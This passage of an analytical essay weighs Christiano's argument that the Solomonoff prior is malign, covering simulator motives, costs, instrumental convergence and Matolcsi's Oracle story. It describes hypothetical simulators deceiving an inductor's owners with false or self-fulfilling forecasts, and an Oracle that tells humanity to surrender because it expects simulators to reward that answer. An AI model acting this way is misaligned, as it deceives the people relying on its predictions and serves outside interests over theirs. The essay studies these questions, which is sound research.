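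Christiano was describing the exact prior and people who reason about it in the abstract, and he did not suppose that anyone was running the machine. If nobody is running it, simulators needn't fear that a wrong bit will end their world, but they may wonder how their actions can affect a prediction when no signal leaves their universe. Their decisions are connected to predictions because a person who reasons well about the prior tries to work out what such civilizations would do. If they decide to write a message, that person will tend to predict that they write it.

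Christiano acknowledged that some civilizations might not see this as a reason to act, and he thought many people would disagree with him mainly on this point. If only a small fraction of agents reason this way, the simulators' weight falls accordingly, and if none do, his argument fails. He considered the argument more robust if the person using the prior simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to manipulation. A commitment would then cause that person's beliefs to change, which gives a motive even to followers of causal decision theory, who judge an act by its effects. But the person would need enough computing power to run the simulations, and the civilizations would have to commit early.

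### Acting without feedback

The simulators in Christiano's story can never find out whether any of their messages worked, because a machine's work tapes run the same way whatever anyone does with its output. Any machine that gave them a reply would have to get it from its own program or input, and so would be a different machine.

Cohen thought this ruled out the most natural way of dealing with their ignorance, which is to guess how the output works and act as if the guess were correct. He gave the example of a gambler choosing between two arms, one that always pays 0.9 and another that pays either 0 or 1, with equal probability. If the gambler can't find out what the second arm pays, the sensible choice is to pull the first, not to flip a coin and act as if it had revealed the answer. Cohen agreed that random guesses can be an excellent strategy when a player learns from the results. In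 Thompson sampling, for example, a player chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, and updates those probabilities after each payout.

Suppose the second arm pays the same amount every time and the gambler has 100 pulls. A gambler who sees each payout can try the second arm once, then stay with it if it pays 1 or switch to the first if it pays 0. The expected total is 94.55, compared with 90 for always pulling the first arm. If the payouts are hidden until the end, a gambler who picks an arm by coin flip and sticks with it can expect only 70.

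But the coin flip is a bad idea here because the second arm pays less on average. If it had a 1 percent chance of paying 1,000, its average payout would be 10, and the gambler should pull it every time, even without ever seeing a result. Similarly, simulators can have a reason to act without feedback if the chance of success multiplied by the possible gain is large enough. Unlike the gambler, they can also take many actions at once.

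Feedback would help the simulators most if there were many equally plausible channels. Suppose there are 1,000, only one works, and the simulators can write on 100 at a time. With feedback, they would find the working channel in at most ten rounds. Without it, they have a 10 percent chance of including that channel and never improve, which is a penalty of 3.3 bits. In Cohen's example with 3^80 equally likely lists, even a civilization that could cover 10^24 of them would have a penalty of about 47 bits.

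Feedback is much less useful to simulators if short reading rules have much more weight than long ones. Suppose the most likely channel has half the total weight, the next has a quarter, and so on. The first ten channels then have 99.9 percent of the weight, and simulators who write on all ten would gain almost nothing from learning which one works. So the lack of feedback is a serious problem for simulators only if their ignorance is close to the total ignorance that Cohen first described.

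A civilization might still refuse to keep working if it would never see a result. If 99 in 100 refused, the penalty would be 6.6 bits, which is small if the simulators have anything like the lead that Christiano imagined. It would be more damaging if every civilization misjudged which reading rules are short, for example because its habits of computer science made some rules look simpler than they are. They would never see a result that could correct the error, and covering more channels would protect them only if the right one was included.

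## Would the effort be worth more than other uses of the same resources?

Even if there are real inductors to target, their owners trust them, and the channel for influencing them works, simulators might still have better uses for their computers. X4vier raised this objection in a 2018 blog post, which LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*.

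Christiano first answered that the calculations don't take much computing power in total, and that simulators could do them once and send the results through many channels. X4vier replied that simulators have to do much more than predict one data stream. They must first simulate all kinds of universes to find out which ones they care about and where people use the prior for important decisions. They may then have to simulate their own universe to decide which channels to use. Even then, they gain only a little influence over somebody's beliefs, because many rivals with opposing values are competing for it. X4vier thought there was a good chance the simulators would rather use the computation for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

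The prior ignores running time, so this work adds no bits to the simulators' program. But as Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the people inside the program care about running time, because they could use the same computers for other things.

Christiano agreed that he had been wrong to focus on the effort of keeping up with the target's data in real time. He still believed that the search was easy enough, but admitted that the question was a little complicated and that his original post hadn't argued for his answer. He also thought that simulators mainly need a simple model of their own physics, which should take much less work than simulating their whole universe. X4vier ended up agreeing with him, though neither had quantified the effort or its benefit.

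### Two ways for a simulation to be unrewarding

Simulating an inductor may have no value to a civilization apart from the influence it gains. A civilization that values happiness, for example, could instead run a happy copy of one of its members, which it would value directly, unlike a stranger's camera feed. The influence alone would then have to justify the whole effort, so whether the civilization has a motive depends on how much computation the project takes.

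Many civilizations would run some of these simulations for other reasons. The people in Christiano's story simulate vast numbers of other civilizations to study their intellectual history. If they would do 99 percent of the computation out of curiosity, the influence has to justify only the remaining 1 percent and the resources needed to control a channel. In a speculative addendum, Xu also imagines simulators who want to make good predictions, even about unimportant decisions. They would find the work rewarding, but he isn't sure their influence would be malign.

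The simulations could also be bad by the standards of the people who run them. To match real data, simulators have to reproduce a society's wars and famines, and they can't make anyone's life better without spoiling the match. A kind civilization that believes simulated people suffer therefore has a stronger reason than an indifferent one to choose the happy copies.

A simulation can also be unrewarding because its benefits occur in a universe that the simulators never observe. A civilization that wants only good experiences for its own members would gain nothing from those benefits, so any resources it used would be wasted. But a civilization that wants people to flourish wherever they are would value the benefits just as much without seeing them, as someone can reasonably leave money for a forest that will mature after her death.

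More efficient computers can make the project worthwhile for civilizations that care about other universes, but they can't make a civilization care. A commenter in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* argues that you would also have to accept that other universes exist in a way that makes dealing with them desirable. Simulators who regard other universes as mere mathematics would also put the payoff at zero, even if they care about strangers they consider real.

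### When is the project worthwhile?

Simulators who do care about other universes should make the attempt if

p × V > L,

where p is the chance of success, V is the value they gain if they succeed, and L is the value of the best local use of the same resources. The chance p has to allow for everything that could go wrong, including the possibility that there are no inductors to influence. V is the value of the influence that the simulators would get after their rivals had taken a share.

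Suppose the project takes 1 percent of a civilization's resources, and fully satisfying the civilization's local goals would be worth 1,000 units. One civilization can nearly satisfy its local goals, because each 5 percent of its resources halves the remaining distance to 1,000. It falls 0.00095 units short if it uses everything locally and 0.0011 units short if it gives 1 percent to the project, so it loses about 0.00014 units by doing the project. Another civilization always values more local computation, and each 1 percent of its resources is worth 10 units, so it loses 10 units.

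The table shows the smallest chance of success that would justify the attempt. In the first and third rows, success is worth as much as everything the civilization could get at home.

| Civilization | L | V | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly satisfied at home, with separate goals for other universes | 0.00014 | 1,000 | 1 in 7 million |
| Nearly satisfied, and indifferent to where its goals are met | 0.00014 | 0.0011 | 13 percent |
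| Always wants more local computation | 10 | 1,000 | 1 percent |
| Always wants more computation anywhere, and the target's universe has 1,000 times as much | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The second row shows that having little left to do at home isn't enough to make the effort worthwhile. If a civilization wants a certain amount of happiness and doesn't mind where it occurs, it already has nearly all it wants, and success elsewhere could add only the last 0.0011 units. The civilizations most likely to be tempted are those that have little left to do at home but still want something elsewhere.

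In the fourth row, the civilization gives up as much as in the third but could gain a thousand times more. A gain this large is plausible because only owners with enormous computing power could run the simulators' program long enough to reach the message. But the simulators can't simulate such owners, which lowers p.

X4vier's point about rivals can determine whether the effort is worthwhile. If the simulators expect only 1 percent of the influence, V falls to a hundredth of the figure in the table. The civilization in the first row would still act on a one in 70,000 chance of success, but the one in the third row would break even only if success were certain.

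In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth says one obstacle is that simulators would have to care very much about influencing other universes. That is true of civilizations that always have good local uses for their computers, but a nearly satisfied civilization could care much less and still make the effort. It would act on a one-in-7,000 chance of success even if success were worth 1 unit to it instead of 1,000. Christiano's story is about such a civilization, which would hardly miss the tiny fraction of its resources it spent on the project.

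### Does it help to do the calculation once?

Xu replies to the objection from computing power that the effort is relatively fixed while the number of other universes is large, so influence over them may be worth the computation. Suppose a civilization spends a million units learning how to influence inductors and 1 unit reproducing each target's data, and expects to gain 3 units from each target. With ten targets, it loses 999,980 units. It breaks even at 500,000 targets and gains a net 2 units from each one after that. But if each target were worth only half a unit, every additional target would make the loss larger.

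Doing the calculation once and broadcasting the result, as Christiano suggested, saves effort on channels but not on targets, because each inductor has seen different data. The search effort also grows with the number of targets. If one simulated society in a million has a suitable inductor, each new target requires simulating another million societies, unless the simulators have a theory of where to look. Even if simulating a society took only one ten-thousandth of a unit, the simulators would use 100 units to find a target worth 3. Xu himself calls the amount of computation an empirical question.

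The channels need resources too. In *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano says some methods of sending a message take extremely few resources, while others need extraordinary high-energy experiments or very complex machinery. The simulators choose among them partly by how many resources each needs, and Xu adds that they can avoid channels that would interfere with other things they value. If simulators have a large advantage over honest programs, Christiano expects them to bargain with competing civilizations early in their history. They would then use only enough resources to ensure that simulators as a group have most of the weight, rather than waste more on competing with each other.

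Xu suggests that simulators who take over a universe could also use it to influence inductors in more universes. If each success led on average to half of another, the total gain would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or twice the original. Xu thinks this effect might be quite strong, or might amount to nothing because a universe with a longer description adds much less weight in the prior.

### Simulating only the decision-maker

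David Matolcsi argues in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* that simulators can leave out nearly everything in the target's world. In his story, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilization makes territorial demands, and humanity asks the Oracle whether the human president will later approve more of going to war or of giving in.

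By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because a civilization would need few resources to run millions of short simulations of an Oracle at such a moment for every real one, and that the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. It therefore expects them to show it a disapproving president if humanity is told to fight and an approving one if humanity is told to give in. Since its only job is to predict what it will observe, it answers that giving in is more likely to win the president's approval.

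When the aliens take over his planet, a farmer protests, asking why simulators who only want to influence Oracles would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The Oracle replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed beyond the one sentence it has heard from him. The simulators need to produce only what reaches the Oracle, so they can leave out the farmer's childhood, his fields and the rest of his planet.

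The possible saving is enormous. An observer who receives ten million bits per second for 80 years takes in about 10^16 bits, while Earth contains about 10^51 electrons. But storing what an observer sees is much easier than working out what it should see, which includes the farmer's sentence, the president's reports and the aliens' demands.

Simulators can use any plausible sentence to influence Matolcsi's Oracle, since the Oracle only has to conclude that simulations like its own are common. An exact Solomonoff inductor is harder to influence. It rules out any program that gets a bit of its data wrong, so the simulators must produce the sentence that the real farmer spoke. They may not be able to find that out without simulating him, his planet and much of its history. So a simulation that uses few resources works best against a target that reasons loosely about simulators, and it gives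 much less support to the original argument about the prior.

Matolcsi also has a reply for an Oracle that assumes everyone around it exists. Many pivotal decisions will probably be made before humanity has spread beyond Earth and the nearest stars. He argues that the resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth are still worth little compared with influence over the future of an entire universe.

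Simulators could further reduce the resources they need by combining large and small simulations. Matolcsi guesses that a civilization might run one detailed simulation of Earth, then branch off small simulations of people at the moments it finds interesting. If the detailed simulation took a million units of resources and each branch took one, running it with a million branches would take 2 million units, compared with a trillion for a million detailed simulations.

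In a comment quoted in Wyeth's post, Wei Dai imagined a version that would take far more resources. A civilization would run a trillion simulations in parallel, each something like a full-scale physical reconstruction of the target's world, with hidden nanobots to influence events. To save resources, it could stop each simulation a while after intervening, then start another from an untouched simulation. Wei Dai thought the number of simulations would more than make up for civilizations that never took part. If weight grows in proportion to the number of simulations, a trillion of them add about 40 bits, enough to offset participation as low as one civilization in a trillion. But a civilization would still have to want the influence enough to build them all.

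Matolcsi points out that simulators in Christiano's version might need only one simulation, if they put its output in a place with a very short description. They could then raise the output's weight by copying it to other such places, which should take far fewer resources than running the simulation again.

### What if the history has to be exact?

Christiano conceded to X4vier that the true prior might be benign on real data if simulators had to reproduce history exactly, because doing so could take so many resources.

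To see how much this could matter, suppose the simulators get the broad course of a society's history right but not its details, and the inductor's camera records a letter of 400 characters. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, so simulators who had to guess the letter would lose about 400 bits. That is the entire lead they had in Christiano's example of the camera and the high-energy events. The intended model would not suffer the same loss if the letter followed from its physics, because the prior lets it run the physics for as long as necessary. (If the wording depended on random events, the intended model would need extra bits too, and the simulators wouldn't fall behind on that account.)

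Xu agrees that sensitivity to precise history would make the simulators' work harder, but simulators in universes with a lot of computing power might find it relatively easy to predict simpler universes. Christiano similarly told X4vier that it doesn't matter whether small universes can simulate us if we get attention from very big ones, some of whose inhabitants also care about small universes. By "big" he meant roughly the largest 1 percent of universes in the prior. If only those universes have enough computing power for the project, the penalty is 6.6 bits. If one in 1,000 of their civilizations cares enough about small universes, the penalty rises to about 17 bits. Christiano could easily accept that penalty given the lead he expected, although he repeated that the matter was complicated.

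A civilization with enough computers for the project may still have a better use for them. If it values every additional happy copy equally, it gives up the same number of copies by running the project whether it has a thousand computers or a trillion. A larger universe reduces this loss only if each additional computer is worth less to a civilization that already has more of them. For example, if value grows with the logarithm of computation, and the project takes 1 percent of one civilization's computers, a civilization with a million times as many computers would lose about a millionth as much value by running the same project.

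A civilization that values computation equally everywhere should compare the computation it uses with what it might gain. Matolcsi's argument is strong if the simulators can simulate Earth alone, because Earth contains less than one part in 10^27 of the ordinary matter in the observable universe. The argument is much weaker if they need our exact history and know only our universe's physical laws and initial state. They might then have to simulate the entire universe up to the decision. That could take more computation than anyone in our universe will ever be able to use, so the project would be a loss even if it were certain to give them control of our whole universe. A civilization with almost no other use for its computation might still go ahead.

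## Would civilizations with different goals settle on the same strategy?

Based on instrumental convergence, Xu expects many kinds of civilization to want influence over inductors. But a civilization that has run out of good uses for its computers may still have no use for influence over another universe.

### Resources at home and resources elsewhere

The thesis comes from work on artificial intelligence. In 2008 Steve Omohundro listed several "basic AI drives", including self-preservation, preserving one's goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, a drive in this sense is a "tendency which will be present unless specifically counteracted". Bostrom (2012) paired a similar claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. He argued that sufficiently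 intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

It is easy to believe that civilizations with different goals would all seek resources at home, since a civilization that wants temples and one that wants theorems both need matter and energy. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu extends this claim to resources in other universes, but the same reason doesn't support the extension. A civilization can't bring home anything it gains in another universe, so resources there serve only goals that concern what happens there.

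Two civilizations could have the same physics, the same technology and the same passion for music, but different goals. One wants as many concerts as possible in its own universe, and the other wants as many as possible anywhere. Both spread out, build computers and study physics, and for a billion years they behave identically. Then both discover that they could try to take over an inductor's universe, which has room for 10^15 concerts, by giving up 10^9 concerts at home. The civilization that wants concerts anywhere should try if its chance of success is better than one in a million, while the one that only wants concerts in its own universe should refuse even if success is certain.

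Even if we learned that nearly all advanced civilizations expand within their own universes, we wouldn't know how many would try to influence Solomonoff inductors. That depends partly on whether their goals extend to other universes, which is a question about their preferences. Xu is more confident about instrumental convergence than about guesses at what simulators prefer, which he says are likely to produce errors.

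Some goals are hard to classify. A civilization that wants to survive has to decide whether a copy of itself in another universe would count. If so, it could benefit from persuading an inductor's owners to run the copy. A civilization may also have indirect reasons to care about other universes. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that convergence has exceptions when other agents respond to what an agent wants. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because this makes deals easier. Likewise, a civilization that cares only about its own universe but uses an inductor there might help civilizations in other universes if they agreed not to influence its predictions, provided it believed that such bargains between universes work.

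A minority of civilizations with such goals may be enough for Christiano's argument. But without convergence across universes, it is hard to say why the share should be one in 100 rather than one in a trillion.

### What would random goals favour?

Philosophers have also questioned how much follows from arbitrary goals within a single universe. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from his further claim that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow draws the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, he says, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it. Similarly, a civilization might like to control another universe and still have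 good reason not to try.

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random. Her desires assign a number to every complete way the world could be, and we draw each number independently of the others. He proves that, for any two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute about simulators. If a complete way the world could be includes what happens in other universes, a random goal will almost never be indifferent to them, and the musicians who care only about concerts at home would be a rare exception. But a random goal is as likely to favour leaving an inductor alone as manipulating it, so random goals don't generally favour manipulation.

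Gallow finds that when Sia has more than two options, random desires favour actions that leave less to chance. Suppose a civilization has three options. Two have certain outcomes, and the third, trying to influence an inductor, has two equally likely outcomes. If the value of every outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, the attempt is the best option for 30 percent of random goals, compared with 35 percent for each of the others. Spreading the attempt's outcome over countless possibilities would lower its share to 25 percent, a penalty of 2 bits.

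The penalty grows with the number of options. Gallow proves that, with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one, which limits the penalty to n − 1 bits. If a civilization has 20 alternatives with certain outcomes, the penalty for attempting manipulation would be close to 20 bits if the result were extremely uncertain, but only 4.4 bits if it were certain. However, it isn't obvious that manipulation leaves more to chance than doing nothing, since what the inductor's owners would do on their own may be harder to predict than what they would do under the civilization's influence.

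Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that give an agent more choices later. This bias favours keeping resources at home, where the civilization can go on making choices, over using them in a universe it can't observe. Copies of the civilization there could also make choices, but it is unclear whether those should count as the original civilization's choices.

The last of Gallow's biases is towards preserving one's desires, so a civilization that starts out caring only about its own universe would tend to stay that way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, a civilization could widen or narrow its concerns over billions of years without being irrational.

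Gallow found no such bias towards acquiring resources. A reader of the draft Gallow posted for comment thought he had compared the wrong things. The reader imagined one agent that makes a million small changes to the world, and another that improves its technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires may be no more likely to favour one particular outcome than another, but the reader wanted to know whether the best plan is more likely to include the improvement, which lets the agent do more afterwards whatever it wants. This is a good defence of convergence at home, but it doesn't extend to inductors, because controlling one doesn't make anything the civilization does at home more effective.

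Random goals are also a problematic way to estimate how many civilizations would take part, because the competition within the prior depends on the actual fraction that do, not on our average guess. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls a goal convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue it, and uses the randomness to represent our ignorance of what the agent wants. Suppose simulators would have a 30-bit lead if every civilization took part, and we think it equally likely that half of them do or that one in a trillion does. Simulators are then equally likely to be 29 bits ahead or 10 bits behind. Subtracting 2 bits for the average participation rate of 25 percent would leave out the chance that they are behind.

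Evolved goals aren't random, and they may not be unified either. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes convergence arguments for treating an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal, when evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. A civilization of such agents might include a few members who care about distant events and many who don't. The few might get a small budget for influencing Solomonoff inductors, or they might be outvoted.

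Even civilizations with identical goals could disagree about whether a message helps. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one family of accounts, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. A civilization that sees no link between its messages and an outsider's predictions would then not send any, whatever its values.

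### Do opposing goals cancel out?

Civilizations that take part may want contradictory things. Xu considers the objection that their influence on any decision should cancel out on average, so simulators would expect to achieve very little and not try.

He replies that a single simple universe may have most of the influence under a given version of the prior. This reply only works if there are few rivals, since 1,000 civilizations with programs 10 bits longer could almost match that universe's influence by acting together.

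Xu also points out that civilizations with different values care about different decisions, so few of them may compete over any one. This needn't weaken their total influence. If each civilization cares about only one decision in 1,000, about a thousandth of them will try to influence any given decision, but each can put 1,000 times as much weight on it.

Even if simulators with opposing goals cancelled each other out and gained almost nothing, the inductor's owners would still lose a reliable prediction. Suppose the intended model has a weight of 1 and correctly predicts that the next bit is 1, while simulators with a combined weight of 500 output 1 and others with a combined weight of 500 output 0. The inductor then gives 1 a probability of only 50.05 percent.

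Cole Wyeth suggested that simulators' influences might not cancel out even if they failed to coordinate, because their values could have enough in common to push predictions in the same direction. He was answering a critic who thought that we can't infer anything about what simulators want from the fact that they exist. Civilizations that choose to influence inductors may well have more similar values than civilizations in general. For example, they all care about other universes, though they could still disagree about what should happen there.

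### Can a trillion simulations make up for those who abstain?

In a comment that Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wei Dai says explicitly that the argument needs a widely shared motive. Wei Dai compares civilizations that use the prior with civilizations that simulate those users, in universes with the same laws of physics but possibly different starting conditions. The argument requires the simulating civilizations to have not much less combined weight than the civilizations that use the prior. For this to hold, a civilization that gets as far as using the prior must be fairly likely to go on to develop the simulation technology and want to use it this way.

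Civilizations with different goals could plausibly all develop powerful computers, because these help with almost any goal. That doesn't mean they would want to use them to influence strangers. Wei Dai expected the large number of simulations to make up for the civilizations that abstain. A trillion simulations would be worth about 40 bits if each added its full weight.

However, each program outputs only one string of bits, so it has to specify which simulation to read. Picking one out of a trillion also takes about 40 bits. If those bits add to the program's length, each of the 2^40 programs has 2^(−40) times the weight of a program with only one simulation to read, and together they have exactly the same weight as that program.

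Whether it is an extra requirement depends on how programs find their targets. In the table below, a universe has 2^100 places a program could read from, all equally hard to specify, and each simulation takes up one place.

| How programs find a simulation | Bits to pick out one of a trillion | Bits for all of them together | Gain over a single simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By address, in a universe with 2^100 places | 100 | 60 | 40 |
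| By address, in a universe that must be a trillion times larger to hold them | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| By number, from a list of simulations | 40 | 0 | 0 |

(The last row leaves out the bits needed to describe what counts as a simulation, which are the same for one simulation as for a trillion.)

The 40-bit gain remains in the first row because a program needs a 100-bit address to read from anywhere in that universe, whether it contains one simulation or a trillion. Locating the real user of the prior, in a universe of the same size, also takes 100 bits. Wei Dai's example is closest to this case, since both universes have the same physics and the simulations are something like full-scale reconstructions.

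In the second row, the simulators can at best match the real user, and only if every civilization takes part. If one in 1,000 does, they are 10 bits behind. More simulations therefore help only if they fill a larger share of the universe, which agrees with Christiano's tentative rule about the share that cameras and channels take up.

Real addresses vary in length, which also limits the gain. If a civilization can put one simulation at a 20-bit address, a trillion more at 100-bit addresses add only as much weight as one at a 60-bit address, about a trillionth of what the civilization already had. Wyeth thought that running a trillion simulations instead of one certainly wouldn't multiply a civilization's weight by a trillion. That is right if simulators can already use a very short address, but too strong if all addresses are equally long.

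### Wyeth's list of demands

Wyeth wrote his post in 2025, after conversations at a conference had made him take the argument more seriously than before. He listed what it demands of the simulators' universe:

- It has to be computationally simple.
- It has to evolve intelligent life, without a description of intelligence built into the program.
- It probably has to do so fairly quickly.
- Its inhabitants have to care very much about influencing the rest of the mathematical multiverse.
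- They need a lot of computing power that they can actually use.
- They may have to coordinate with other civilizations that are trying the same thing. This could be difficult, because none of them can calculate the prior and so they may struggle to reason about each other.

The inductor's universe must be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about the simulators, though presumably they can do so only approximately.

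Wyeth gave no probabilities for these conditions, and a long list of them doesn't necessarily mean a large penalty. The program's length already includes the bits for a simple universe and an early moment. If caring, computing power and coordination were independent, and one civilization in ten satisfied each, together they would add about 10 bits.

He suspects that caring about other mathematical universes is a philosophical mistake, but leaves the argument for another occasion. If he is right, whether civilizations would correct the mistake depends on what kind it is. A civilization might wrongly believe that those universes exist in the same way as its own, and we could expect billions of years of philosophy to correct that error. If it just has an odd preference, the orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect intelligence to remove it. The correction would also have to be extremely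 reliable, because even if 99.9 percent of civilizations abandoned the mistake, the penalty would be only about 10 bits.

The case for simulators persuaded Wyeth only partly. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the inductor runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, the data might have come from inside a star, so it needs extra bits to explain why they come from a robot's sensor. A civilization that cares only about decision-makers provides much of that explanation. Wyeth compared this to an argument aimed at someone who believes that minds are separate from matter. The argument is that this person was unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator made the universe with them in mind. He summed it up as "I think, therefore God exists." He believes that Solomonoff induction gives more weight to this kind of argument than we might.

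He concludes that the argument for a malign prior isn't obviously logically flawed. But even if a universe meets every requirement, he doesn't expect its simulators to start drastically ahead of their rivals, and he expects them to lose probability over time. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". He is judging the whole argument, so we can't infer from this how rare he thinks the motive is.

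### Would simulators who want to survive tell lies?

Even a civilization with purely local goals might keep its output accurate so that nobody switches its world off, a motive Cohen described. He thought this would be much more common than deception. His 5-bit penalty for the decision to deceive reflects his view that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to influence their output would be trying to survive.

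Christiano considered this faulty metaphysics on the civilization's part. But people can act on a mistaken belief, and self-preservation is on Omohundro's list.

These civilizations would make the inductor safer. Suppose that all the simulators who imitate its data have 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. If they all lie at the crucial moment, the false prediction gets a probability of 99.9 percent. If only one in 32 lies, it gets about 3 percent. Increasing the simulators' lead over the intended model wouldn't help the liars, because the honest simulators would gain just as much. (A 3 percent chance of disaster might still be enough to change a cautious owner's decision.)

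This protection depends on the honest simulators imitating the same data as the liars. If the honest simulators spread their effort over every data stream for which someone uses the prior, while the liars concentrate on the 1 in 1,000 that are important, the liars have about 32 times as much weight on those streams. The false prediction then gets a probability of about 97 percent.

The wish to survive also gives a civilization no reason to be honest if it expects the inductor's owners to switch the machine off after one last prediction. It would then have nothing to lose by lying, and might gain something if the lie persuades them to keep the machine running. It would not always need to lie, because some predictions, such as a forecast of a bank run, make themselves true. A civilization could choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast makes the owners more dependent on the inductor, and they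 would never catch it in an error.

Cohen's other motive, convincing whoever is watching that virtue pays, requires a civilization to care about people in another universe. The motive sounds kinder than the usual agenda, and a civilization that rewarded virtue at home might think it wasn't deceiving anyone. But the inductor's owners want to know what will happen in their own world, and a well-meant false prediction can do as much damage as a hostile one.

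In his nuclear waste example, suppose the owners can store their waste safely for 10 units or cheaply for 1, and a leak from the cheap store would cost them 100. If the inductor's estimate of the chance of a leak is 1 percent, they expect the cheap store to cost 2 units in all, so they choose it. If the true chance is 50 percent, its expected cost is 51.

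## Does the argument assume that aliens reason like expansionist humans?

The charge of projection is that the argument assigns the reasoning of an ambitious, patient human who is interested in computers to minds that evolved under other laws of physics. People came up with the motives of survival, rewarding virtue and taking over other universes by imagining themselves inside a program. Christiano told his story in the first person plural, with us spreading through the universe, mastering physics, and then putting a little of our wealth into influencing outsiders. Xu explained how a being in the Game of Life might choose an output channel by describing what he would do there himself.

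Sceptics also extrapolate from human psychology. Cohen expected most of a civilization's population to oppose any deception that might end their simulation, and he based this on how he imagined humans would feel about it. If we reject every estimate that rests on human psychology, we also lose some of the case against the simulators.

### What can one civilization tell us about the rest?

Xu takes both sides of this dispute in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. In his addendum, he wonders whether simulators who value good predictions for their own sake would want to make our universe more predictable. He then warns that speculating about simulators' preferences "seems likely to produce errors in reasoning". But in his argument from symmetry, he treats human reasoning as evidence of how beings in other universes reason.

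The two positions are compatible if the symmetry covers reasoning but not preferences. Civilizations that study the same prior should arrive at the same theorems, however different their bodies and histories are, but they have no similar reason to want the same things. To influence an inductor, a civilization must want to do so as well as work out how, so the symmetry supports only part of what Christiano's argument requires.

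If we knew that our own civilization would one day influence inductors, we would have strong evidence that such influence is common. A randomly chosen civilization is 500 billion times more likely to do it if half of all civilizations do than if only one in a trillion does, so a single positive case would shift the odds toward the first hypothesis by about 39 bits.

But nobody has observed such a case. We know only that a few people on Earth have described the project, and that they disagree about whether anyone would bother to carry it out. Such people might exist in most civilizations that have computers, including those that never act, so their existence hardly favours either hypothesis. Also, people can ask how common the idea is only if someone in their civilization has thought of it. Everyone who asks will therefore find an example in their own civilization, even if the idea is extremely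 rare.

Human preferences may also be unusual. In Matolcsi's story in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, the Oracle finds human values quite weird compared with what it expects of the average civilization, and thinks the hostile aliens' values are probably more common. This is only a premise of the story, and the Oracle remarks that the reverse could have been true. Even in the story, the oddness of human values affects what the simulators want from the Oracle, but not whether they try to influence it.

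### Empires and city-states

People who study extraterrestrial life have a similar dispute over Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations although many should be much older than ours. The puzzle is hardest to solve if advanced civilizations normally spread from star to star. The astronomer Ćirković (2008) called this assumption an unsupported dogma in *Against the Empire*.

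He compared two deliberately simple models. An "empire-state" spreads among the stars and uses the resources of an ever larger region. A "city-state" stays around its home star, perhaps with a few neighbouring systems, and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently, especially for computation. Spreading too far would make it less efficient, because signals between distant parts would arrive late and degraded.

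Ćirković's main argument is that futurists imagine advanced civilizations using new means to pursue old biological goals. Futurists often explain human expansion by natural selection, which favoured ancestors who filled every available niche and left many descendants. The same futurists expect advanced civilizations to become postbiological, for example by moving their minds into computers. Ćirković pointed out that such beings would have no genes to pass on and no competitors for their niche, so if the biological explanation is right, most of their motive for expansion should disappear.

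He also doubted that a civilization would be forced to leave home when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion converts less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the dead star's gravitational field could supply at least ten times as much. Expansion would use a lot of resources and destroy alien ecosystems. A civilization could also turn the forces needed for expansion against its own citizens. Astronomers have found no galaxy-wide empires, even in other galaxies.

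*Fermi's Paradox* (2009) connects this model with Haqq-Misra and Baum's proposal that civilizations stay compact or grow very slowly because large-scale expansion is unsustainable. That explanation depends less on what aliens want, since even a civilization that wanted an empire would be unable to sustain one.

The argument from lost motives is weaker than it looks, because a motive can outlast the conditions that produced it, especially in beings that can copy their minds exactly, and Ćirković gives no way to measure how many would drop it. His alternative also comes from human history, since he models his city-states partly on ancient Greece. He admits that his historical arguments are his weakest, but says that history supports the opposite view just as weakly and that nobody can claim to be free of anthropocentric bias.

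Even if Ćirković is right, city-states could make good simulators, because they are devoted to computation and he expects them to watch the rest of the galaxy closely through tiny probes. But they would lack territory. If a program is equally likely to read its bits near any of a galaxy's 100 billion stars, a civilization that controls only one star is about 37 bits behind one that controls them all. It could recover some of those bits by sending probes to write where the program is most likely to read.

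A civilization's ethics might matter more. Ćirković argues that taking control of another intelligent species' resources is an act of aggression, and harder to justify in the far future than similar acts are today. Deceiving an inductor's owners to control their universe would be the same kind of aggression. A civilization that stays at home out of respect for others would probably leave their inductors alone too.

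### Can rare expanders dominate?

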